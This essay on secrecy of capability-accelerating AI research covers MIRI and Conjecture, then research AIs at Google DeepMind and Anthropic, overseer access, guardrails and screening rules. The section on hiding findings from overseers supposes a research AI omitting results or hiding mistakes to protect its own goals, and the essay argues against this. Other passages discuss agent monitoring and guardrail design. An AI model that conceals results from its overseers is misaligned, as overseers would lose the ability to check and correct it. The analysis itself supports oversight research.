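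The project aimed to find practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. By 2020 neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the rest turned to new experiments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches.

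Soares had expected secrecy to hurt fundraising, but MIRI didn't run out of money. It reported receiving about $6.4 million in support during 2020, and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser, partly because its plans were unsettled. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years in a grant that year, the largest MIRI had received. MIRI might have raised more if it had published more. Its money came largely from a few big funders, so these figures are a poor guide to how a secretive organisation would do with ordinary donors.

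Soares said the failure might have come from mistakes in carrying out the project, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory, but he didn't know which. Secrecy could have contributed to any of these, for example by keeping away a critic who would have seen the flaw in the theory, or it could have made no difference.

A project this ambitious would probably have failed anyway. Suppose it had a 90% chance of failing if secrecy does no harm, and a 95% chance if secrecy is harmful. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should think, after the failure, that secrecy is harmful with probability:

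0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The failure of MIRI's unpublished research provides little evidence about whether withholding findings slows safety work. A useful comparison would need several similar projects, some open and some closed, and nobody has one. MIRI published some research in the same period, such as new mathematical frameworks for describing agents, but warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

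The closed programme had a cost regardless of why it failed. MIRI's 2020 account only outlines the failed approach, so other researchers could learn little from it about which ideas to avoid. The same problem affects successes. Soares had said that private work solved the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust the successors it builds. A forum member who believed him noted that he hadn't published the solution, so outsiders couldn't check it or build on it.

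Deciding what to release also takes time. According to the same forum member, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI published it in 2016, so this delay came before the 2018 policy.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its own research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said this was because alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and governments now seemed more willing to act. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon did not present the change as a judgment on secrecy.

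The question of how much MIRI had withheld, and why, came up again in 2025 on a forum for donors and charity workers. A critic wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the critic suggested that MIRI at least report the kind of work, the hours spent and whether the project was still running.

A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated the role of hazards in MIRI's secrecy. MIRI had closed its research because of hazards, but it also withheld full lists of outputs and budgets because it wanted to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and it sought donors who accepted this. Speaking only for himself, he called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The closed programme's main years were earlier, so he may have meant only its last phase.

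The critic's request seems reasonable. Reporting the hours spent on a closed project would barely help a rival, and it would let donors compare effort with results. MIRI's answer also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an organization is withholding information because it is hazardous or because it generally prefers not to explain itself.

### Secrecy and power

Millidge saw the same preference inside organisations. Access to secret projects became a mark of status, and leaders could defend a decision by saying that the reasons for it were too dangerous to share. He thinks this usually happens without bad intentions. But a dishonest leader could use secrecy rules to stop colleagues from sharing what they know about misconduct, or to threaten a whistleblower.

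He gives no specific incidents, so his essay can't show how common such abuse is. Written rules should help limit it. For instance, Conjecture's access documents let project members see who else knows about the project. But the company's chief executive had access to every secret and could veto new members, so staff would have had trouble using those rules to hold him to account.

Governments also need to know how fast AI is advancing to decide when to regulate it, and a company that withholds its findings hides some of that progress from them. Suppose that a law requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company with a secret method that cuts the computation needed for training to a third could use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to build the kind of model the law was meant to cover. It would not have to report the run, and the government wouldn't know that its threshold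 was out of date.

Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap. Patel and Han estimate a gain of 1.57 times a year from public recipes and datasets, while Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year. Over two years, those rates compound to about 2.5 times and 100 times. Epoch AI counts more kinds of training, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference comes from unpublished methods.

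The comparison of developers by Mertens and colleagues covers only released models. A company could use a finding in an internal model for a year, and the finding would not appear in such data until the company released something built with it.

Secret findings can also concentrate power. A company that can train models at a third of its rivals' cost has roughly the same advantage as one with three times as many chips. If it finds new savings as quickly as rivals copy the old ones, it can stay ahead indefinitely. A few executives might then control much more capable systems than anyone else has, and the public would have little chance to object before those systems were in use.

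Publishing the methods would only partly solve the concentration of power. Mertens and colleagues found that performance at the frontier depends mostly on computing power, so most of the benefit would go to other companies with large numbers of chips. A university or a small country would learn the methods and still be unable to train a frontier model. Publication would spread power from one company to several, some of which might be more careless than the first. The concentration of power is therefore a better argument for outside supervision than for releasing every method.

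### Reporting progress without the method

A company can disclose that it has made progress without explaining how. OpenAI did something like this with o1, but the announcement may have helped DeepSeek, which appeared to nearly match the model within months. Disclosing a result can therefore reveal part of the method if it shows rivals which direction to try.

Combining findings into one figure would give away less. A company could report every six months how much computing power it needs to match the performance of an older model. If it had found three methods that cut computing needs by factors of 2, 1.3 and 1.1, and the savings didn't overlap, it would report that training had become 2.9 times more efficient. A regulator could lower a reporting threshold accordingly. Rivals would learn that there were savings to find, but not that one of them came from the order of the training data.

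Because savings often overlap, the company should measure the total directly. It would train models with the old and new recipes until they reached the same score, then compare how much computation each used. It would need to repeat this at several model sizes, since gains can shrink or disappear as models grow. An outside auditor could watch the runs and sign the result without publishing the recipe. Without an auditor, a company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation.

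Conjecture would probably dislike even this, since it preferred outsiders not to know how many secret projects it had. Giving the figure to a regulator in confidence and publishing it some months later would reduce the risk, but the delay should be short if the purpose is to let people respond before the next generation of models. Anthropic's Risk Reports can already omit training details in a similar way, though they cover risk rather than the rate of algorithmic progress.

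Safety researchers who need the method itself would gain little from such a figure. They could not check the experiment for mistakes or use the technique to make their own tests cheaper. To help them, the operator would have to share the finding at a restricted disclosure level, with enough people outside the original team to catch its errors.

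## What changes when an AI system makes the findings

MIRI and Conjecture wrote their secrecy rules for people, who talk to colleagues, change jobs and can decide to keep quiet. Research AIs now make capability findings inside the companies that train frontier models, and those companies use the findings.

### What research AIs have found

Google DeepMind built a research AI that sped up the training of the language models it runs on. The system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), searches for better computer programs. Two Gemini models propose changes to existing code. One is fast and supplies a wide range of ideas, and the other is stronger and supplies better ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program. The system stores the programs in a database and puts promising ones into the models' next prompts, so the models can try to improve them further.

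One result was a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini relies on. It made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If f is the share of training time that the operation used to take, then:

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 5%

Even an infinitely fast version would have cut training time by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.

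Google DeepMind announced these gains in May 2025 and referred readers to a white paper for the details. By then, Google had been using the scheduling rule for more than a year. Outsiders soon built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source ones that followed AlphaEvolve's release. By October, *CodeEvolve* (2025) described another that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison didn't include Google's training code, so it can't show whether an outsider could have found the same savings in that code.

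Anthropic tests every new Claude model on the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It published the scores but not the faster code, which would probably be of little use to a competitor.

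Another Anthropic experiment gave research AIs more freedom and a safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Agents running on Claude proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found with agents working in parallel. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

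People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic published the work in April 2026 as safety research. A version that did transfer might also count as a capability-accelerating finding, since a developer could use it to train strong models on tasks where correct answers are scarce. Training on human feedback was likewise both safety research and a capability-accelerating finding.

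Google DeepMind and Anthropic each decided what to release after seeing the results. The AI Scientist, an agentic system, carries a project through to publication, so its operator would have to interrupt it to keep a finding private.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale, devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

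Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-produced work is risky. A rater that overestimates Claude's contribution would raise the figure even if the research hadn't changed.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, then studied the effect on speed, spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute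 had not caused the change. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, is that about 80% of the speedup comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

The index and the speed estimate are consistent if people and AI working jointly account for much of the gain. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude's part now takes no time while everything else goes at its old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times faster. To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times faster. METR did hear at Anthropic that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance, with fully autonomous work contributing less.

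| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8× | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity, according to Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4× (median) | Self-reported |
| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | AI does the rating |
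| Pace of improvement, October 2026 | 2× (1.3–3×) | Well-specified tasks only; most of the evidence is secret |

Self-reported productivity gains keep rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the newer figure is accurate, research could speed up by much less, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to review the code.

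The timing is also in dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by mid-July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model probably had not met it.

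### Many small findings

A screening rule designed for rare, dramatic discoveries would have missed AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. That is a compute multiplier of 1.01, which would save a competitor 1.35 days at the fifteenfold yearly growth used in the earlier model of delay. If a research AI produced a hundred such findings, they would save about 135 days in total, provided the savings didn't overlap. In practice they would overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but the total could still be large even when no single finding looks hazardous.

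AI systems would produce too many findings for a procedure like Conjecture's, in which a coordinator discusses each project with its leader. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each proposed one improvement a month, there would be about 1,000 proposals a day. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

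Checking the findings for hazards is also difficult. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets software check that each step is correct, but nobody could read 17.4 million lines to decide whether they contained anything hazardous.

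A research AI can test its ideas as well as propose them, so a log of its confirmed results would be much more useful to a competitor than the same number of speculative papers.

Research AIs probably also shorten the counterfactual lead time, because a competitor with a similar system can look for the same findings. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which took only hours to set up. It rediscovered the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. This suggests that such searches often reach answers other people have already found, but the evidence is weaker because AlphaEvolve's Gemini models may have read some of those answers during training.

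AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the result. Training speed is much easier to score than the honesty of a model's answers, so an operator that gives its research AI problems with clear scores may get mostly capability findings, even if it wanted something else. Anthropic's supervision experiment shows that researchers can score some safety problems too. But the trouble transferring its result to production-scale models shows that a good score can mislead.

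### Sharing between copies

When a person at Conjecture learned a secret, the project leader added that person's name to a list. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, agents shared their findings with one another as part of the method. If the research AI in the opening example posted the reordered training data to a shared channel, every agent reading that channel could use it within minutes, including agents working on the operator's next commercial model.

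Conjecture's leak formula, pⁿ, fits copies of a model even less well than it fits human colleagues. The copies have the same weights, so a trick that makes one reveal a secret will probably work on the rest. A thousandth copy therefore adds little risk, as long as it has no new connection to the outside. Giving any one copy access to the internet or to a customer's files could add much more.

Copies of an AI system are easier to manage than employees in one respect. An operator can run a sensitive experiment in an isolated copy, store the result securely, shut that copy down and start a fresh one that has never seen the finding. An employer can't make a researcher who leaves for a competitor forget what they learned. But the operator has to isolate the copy before the experiment, and may not know by then that the experiment is sensitive. The honesty project, for example, looked like ordinary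 safety work until one run halved the cost of training.

### Acceleration inside the operator

The earlier model of delay covers only competitors. The operator can use a secret finding on the day it is made. If the finding improves the operator's next research AI, that system can look for further findings, and keeping findings secret from outsiders doesn't slow this loop.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new findings become harder to make. Suppose that each doubling in training efficiency makes research s times faster, through better AI, but that the next doubling takes h times as much research. The time between doublings then changes each round by a factor of:

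h / s

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and h is 1.5. If s is 2, the next two doublings take 4.5 and 3.4 months, so progress accelerates. If s is 1.2, they take 7.5 and 9.4 months, so progress slows down. The model leaves out growth in computing power and the time large training runs take, but it shows why the current size of the loop's effect isn't enough to predict whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

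METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't estimate h or s for themselves. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

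According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days. Unlike secrecy, this rule affects the loop inside the company. But it exempts safety work, and the training trick in the opening example came from a safety project.

Much therefore depends on the operator, which may lack adequate safeguards. If a careless company runs a research AI, keeping all the AI's findings secret from outsiders would protect the company's lead but do nothing about the most immediate danger, which comes from the company itself.

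### Logs and memory

Conjecture told members of secret projects to talk to one another rather than write things down. A research AI can't follow that advice because its experiments leave code, scores and transcripts, and some systems need those records to work. AlphaEvolve, for example, builds its next prompts from a database of past programs, so deleting the database would lose the progress of its search.

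Somebody who copied such a database would get the final result and would also learn from the failed attempts which ideas to avoid. The sequence of scores would show how each successful idea developed. A departing employee could remember that reordering the training data helped, but not the results of 10,000 runs.

Safety monitoring adds to the stored records that can contain capability findings. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. They look for immediate threats and for harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and reviewers need records to investigate either. Deleting transcripts to protect capability findings would also delete evidence of an agent's misconduct. Encrypting the records and restricting access is better, though anyone who investigates an incident may still learn the findings.

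Findings can also end up in a model's weights. Suppose that an operator trains its next model on old research logs and then sells access to it. If each query has a chance q of drawing out a secret, the chance that it survives k queries is:

P(no leak) = (1 − q)ᵏ

If a model trained on the logs has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a finding on each query, there is a 37% chance that the finding stays secret through a million queries. An operator that wants to keep its findings secret should leave the logs out of the training data for any model that outsiders can use.

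The Scientist AI would keep no memory between queries, which removes one place where findings could build up. But its world model would learn from data that included the results of experiments it had proposed. Once it had learned from the reordered run, anyone allowed to ask it about training methods could retrieve the finding, so controlling who can query the system would matter as much as controlling who can read the logs.

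### Hiding findings from overseers

A research AI that worries about its operator might leave a result it considers dangerous out of its report. Its overseers could not then check that judgement, which would often be wrong because a single small run is weak evidence. Many apparent improvements shrink or disappear in larger or better-controlled tests.

Well-intentioned concealment also makes other concealment harder to detect. Suppose a research AI omits results for good reasons in one run out of 100, and for bad reasons, such as hiding a mistake or protecting a goal of its own, in one out of 10,000. An omission that an auditor discovers is then about 99% likely to be innocent, and the auditor may reasonably stop investigating omissions. If the AI is never supposed to omit results, every omission deserves an investigation. An operator that trained its model to hide results would also be giving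 it practice in deceiving the people responsible for it.

These are strong reasons for a research AI to report its findings truthfully to its overseers, even findings it considers dangerous. It could still object openly to an experiment, or recommend that the operator not share the result with anyone else. People can examine and overrule an objection, unlike a missing log entry.

Even an AI that reports all its findings honestly can speed up its operator's capabilities work, because the overseers usually work for the company that wants to build the next model. For example, a research AI might report that reordering the data halved the cost of training. A safety reviewer reads the report, and the training team adopts the method the following week.

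Even if an AI system reports everything, a person may not read it. Anthropic's offline monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, or one or two in every thousand, and passes about 50 to people. Those figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see roughly one in every one to two million. Other agents could already be using an important finding that is in the records but that no overseer knows about.

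The operator can reduce the conflict by separating the people who oversee the research AI from the people who train models. The overseers would see every finding and decide which ones the training team sees. This is hard to do in a company where the same experiments serve both groups, and executives could overrule the overseers if a competitor got ahead.

METR's work at Anthropic is a partial precedent. METR evaluates other organisations' models, so it had little use for the training methods. It could see historical data on algorithmic efficiency, benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal documents on autonomous research, though Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

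Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

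Private access still let METR conclude that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration under way, and say so publicly without revealing the methods. But METR was studying findings that Anthropic had already made and in many cases used, and it had no power to stop the company from using them. An overseer meant to prevent harm would have to see a finding before the training team did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, but would not decide who may use a result.

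### The Scientist AI as a capability researcher

The Scientist AI would avoid part of this conflict because its Predictor has no goals and so no reason to leave out a result. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding a second instance of the system as a guardrail to block answers that would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines, such as a forecast that could sway an election. It could also block an answer about cheaper training, but the overseers would need to see what it had blocked. Otherwise, the guardrail would hide findings from them just as an agent might.

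Withholding capability findings is harder to reconcile with the plan to use a Scientist AI to build superintelligence more safely, because the operator would want those findings for the next system. Bengio and colleagues also call for applying the precautionary principle to AI research, as is done in research on making pathogens more dangerous, and for avoiding potentially catastrophic kinds of innovation. The plan is compatible with that principle only if somebody assesses each step before the operator builds on it.

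If the designers are right that extra computing power makes a Scientist AI more accurate and safer, using the training trick internally is less worrying than it would be at a company building agents. The case for keeping the trick from outsiders is at least as strong, because other developers could use it to train agents. A developer of Scientist AI therefore has more reason than most to use its findings and keep them secret, which would also give it a growing private lead. Outsiders would have to trust that its systems were non-agentic and that nobody in the organisation was using the findings to train an agent.

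## How a screening rule for a research AI would work

If the reordered training data is labeled hazardous, the operator still has to decide whether the research AI should propose the experiment, whether to run it, whether to use the result, and whom to tell. The label has different consequences for each decision.

### Four decisions

Nobody knows how an experiment will turn out when the research AI proposes it, so a hazard label at that stage can only lower the experiment's priority. A Scientist AI could do this without refusing anything. Bengio and colleagues would have it favour experiments with high information gain, and an operator could change this design to count only information about safety questions. The system would then seldom choose to test the order of the training examples, because the result would have little bearing on whether the honesty training works.

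Running the experiment turns a guess into a measured result that someone can steal or leak. The label could mean that the research AI has to ask for approval before running the experiment, or that an isolated copy of the AI runs it and the operator shuts that copy down afterwards.

The decision about use affects how fast the operator itself advances. The safety team might use the trick to make its tests cheaper while the operator keeps it out of the next commercial model until that model's safeguards are ready. The decision about sharing sets the disclosure level and is the hardest to reverse.

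### The Scientist AI's guardrail

Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that could apply to any of these decisions. When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI works out the plausible meanings of a written safety rule. It then estimates the probability that the action violates the rule under at least one of those meanings. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

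Suppose the rule forbids experiments that cause serious harm. On a narrow reading, it covers only damage from the experiment itself, such as code escaping from the test machine. On a broad reading, it also covers damage by people who later use the result. If the training experiment has a 0.1% chance of violating the rule on the narrow reading and a 30% chance on the broad one, a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks it only if the broad reading counts as plausible. But the broad reading could also block much ordinary machine-learning research, so somebody has to specify when faster AI progress counts as harm.

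The rule also needs a baseline. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% whatever else the operator does, and publishing the trick raises it to 10.003%. A guardrail that blocks any action leaving the total risk above 5% would block publication, but it would also block every alternative, including doing nothing. A guardrail based on added risk would allow publication, because the increase is only 0.003 percentage points. The choice of baseline matters less for a weapon recipe, because the particular attack it enables is very unlikely without it.

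Each such trick passes easily, but a hundred of them would add about 0.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. To catch them, the operator would have to keep a running total and set a limit on it. It would be more practical to measure that total in days of progress, as in the earlier model of delay, because nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe to three decimal places.

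Bengio and colleagues say the system would block actions according to "our risk tolerances", but they don't say whose tolerances those are. The operator gets most of the benefit from a capability finding while everyone shares the risk, so it has an incentive to set the threshold too high. An outside board or a government would be a better choice to set both the threshold and the definition of harm, since an operator that controlled the definition could make even a strict threshold meaningless. The guardrail can also refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people, who would need to be independent of the operator too.

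### What existing screens check

Researchers have already built screens for AI systems that do science, though mostly to guard against other dangers. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added four checks to an automated research system. These cover the user's request, the discussion among the system's agents, the agents' use of scientific tools, and the finished paper.

The SafeScientist checks work separately, so a warning about an idea may never reach the agents planning the experiment. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, added a shared record of risks that follows a project from idea to review. Before each use of a tool, a language model also judges whether the underlying request is harmful, whether the step completes a dangerous sequence, and whether it is safe by itself. The judgements give a score:

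s = 0.4 × (harmful request) + 0.4 × (dangerous sequence) + r

The terms in brackets are 0 or 1, and r is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe the step looks. SciTrace blocks a step that scores above 0.5 and looks for a safer alternative to one that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. With one of the four models tested, 92.5% of tool calls were safe under SciTrace, compared with 78.1% under SafeScientist.

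SciTrace has nine risk categories, including explosives, pathogens, hacking, privacy and misinformation. None covers faster AI progress, so the experiment on data order would probably score zero and go ahead.

Adding a tenth category would only partly help. SciTrace generally sets a project's overall risk at the level of its most serious warning, so a hundred minor accelerations would together still be rated minor. It also performed worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14 dangerous sequences that SafeScientist had approved one step at a time, compared with 63 of 80 across all fields. The benchmark consists of risky tasks, so these results don't show how often SciTrace would interrupt harmless research.

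A model's ordinary refusals can't replace a screening rule. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey paper on AI scientists, describes an audit of how models responded to prompts related to biological weapons. Their refusals matched what was illegal or culturally notorious more closely than what was hazardous. A cheaper way to train a network is neither illegal nor notorious, so ordinary refusals may miss it. The survey also cites evidence that models working as agents attempt tasks that they refuse in conversation.

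At least one deployed screen covers acceleration. Anthropic limits how much its model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's reason, that this help might speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards, though Anthropic is unsure how severe the risk is. Anthropic estimates that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

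This screen checks users' requests, so it could miss an unexpected result. The honesty project might pass until somebody asked for help using the training trick in a frontier model. The screen could also block legitimate work because, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, the border between frontier development and safety research is blurry.

### Signs of a capability-accelerating finding

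A screen designed for research results could look for five signs. The table shows how an operator might check each one and what the operator would know about the reordered training data after the first run.

| Sign | How to check it | Reordered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compute multiplier | Compare the computation needed to reach the same score | 2, in one small run |
| Generality across models | Repeat with other designs and training recipes | Probably general, but untested |
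| Benefit at scale | Repeat at several model sizes | Unknown |
| Ease of copying | Give the written description to another team or AI | One sentence, so probably easy |
| Safety value | Measure safety gains beyond those expected from greater capability | Cheaper safety tests, but no direct gain |

Some operators may already collect part of this information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests estimating how much AI contributes to AI progress by tracking compute multipliers and other measures, such as the share of code that AI writes.

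To judge the benefit at scale, the operator can fit a trend to the multipliers it measures. If m is the multiplier at an amount of computation C, a simple trend is:

m(C) = m₀ × (C / C₀)^b

Suppose a finding has a multiplier of 1.2 at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.5 at 10²⁰. Then b is about 0.048, and the trend predicts a multiplier of 2.9 at 10²⁶. An extrapolation over six orders of magnitude is a weak basis for a forecast, but the rising multiplier is a good reason to treat this finding more cautiously than one whose multiplier fell from 1.5 to 1.2 over the same range.

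A finding's generality has to be tested directly, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the optimizer Muon would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped in other training setups. Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model predicted the loss almost exactly, without seeing any records of past experiments.

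There is some direct evidence that AI systems can reproduce a finding from a written description. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two models each implement their own ideas and the other's. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two versions changed the score by nearly the same amount. Precise instructions transferred best, while with vague ones the models effectively ran different experiments. To run the same test, an operator could give a fresh research AI only the sentence that might leak and check whether the AI reproduces the saving.

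### Predicting results before a run

A research AI applying the screen has to predict these signs to decide whether to propose or run an experiment. Bansal and colleagues asked five models to predict the effects of 288 ideas on eight machine-learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The weakest model's R² was 0.13.

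All five models underestimated large effects, the ones a screen most needs to catch. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. An operator looking for gains of that size should therefore set the threshold for flagging well below two standard deviations, though this would produce more false alarms.

Predictions may also be less accurate for truly new ideas. An earlier system, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), picked the better of two research ideas 77% of the time on its main test but only 63.6% on unpublished projects. Guessing would give 50%.

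A model predicts gains more accurately when it can see past results. Wang and colleagues gave a model records of earlier experiments from the same setting, and across five settings the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Most of the models in these experiments were small, so the predictions may be less reliable for a frontier training run.

If a tool built to screen out capability findings predicts results well, it could also help the operator's training team find more of them. *TasteVal* (2026) observes that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it, which saves computing power for more uncertain experiments. In a simulated research project with a budget of 24 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that using past records raised the best gain by 15.8%. The list of flagged experiments would also be valuable to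 anyone looking for capability findings, so the operator should guard it as carefully as the findings themselves.

### Measuring safety value

Safety value is difficult to measure because more capable models often also do better on safety tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. They wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and wrote a questionnaire that researchers could use to analyse their own papers. A research AI could complete a similar form for each proposed experiment, although its answers would be predictions.

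After the run, the operator could subtract the safety gain that greater capability would normally bring:

safety value = ΔS − k × ΔC

ΔS is the change in a safety score, ΔC is the change in a capability score, and k is how many points the safety score usually rises for each point of capability. Suppose k is 0.8 and the safety score measures honesty. The reordered training data raises capability by 5 points and honesty by 4, so its safety value is 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. The extra honesty training raises capability by 1 point and honesty by 6, so its safety value is 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 5.2.

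How well the screen works depends heavily on the choice of safety test. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that two tests used to study how people can supervise strong AI systems, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capability. Almost any finding that made models smarter would raise these scores, and a screen that counted the increase as evidence of safety value would let the finding through.

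Even within one benchmark, the correlation with capability can depend on the choice of score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) studied a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a broad knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model approved correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when only the first nine models were included, so an estimate of k from a handful of models could be badly wrong.

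Capability is easier to measure consistently than safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing and found that capability benchmarks tended to rank models in similar orders, while those for refusal, bias and safety detection often disagreed. A company that wanted to use a capability finding could therefore try several safety tests and report the one that improved. Experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) similarly worried that companies might game the definition of "safety" work under rules on safety spending, because the term is hard to define.

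An operator can limit this by choosing the tests before the experiment and asking an outside group to repeat them. Such checks appear to be rare. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

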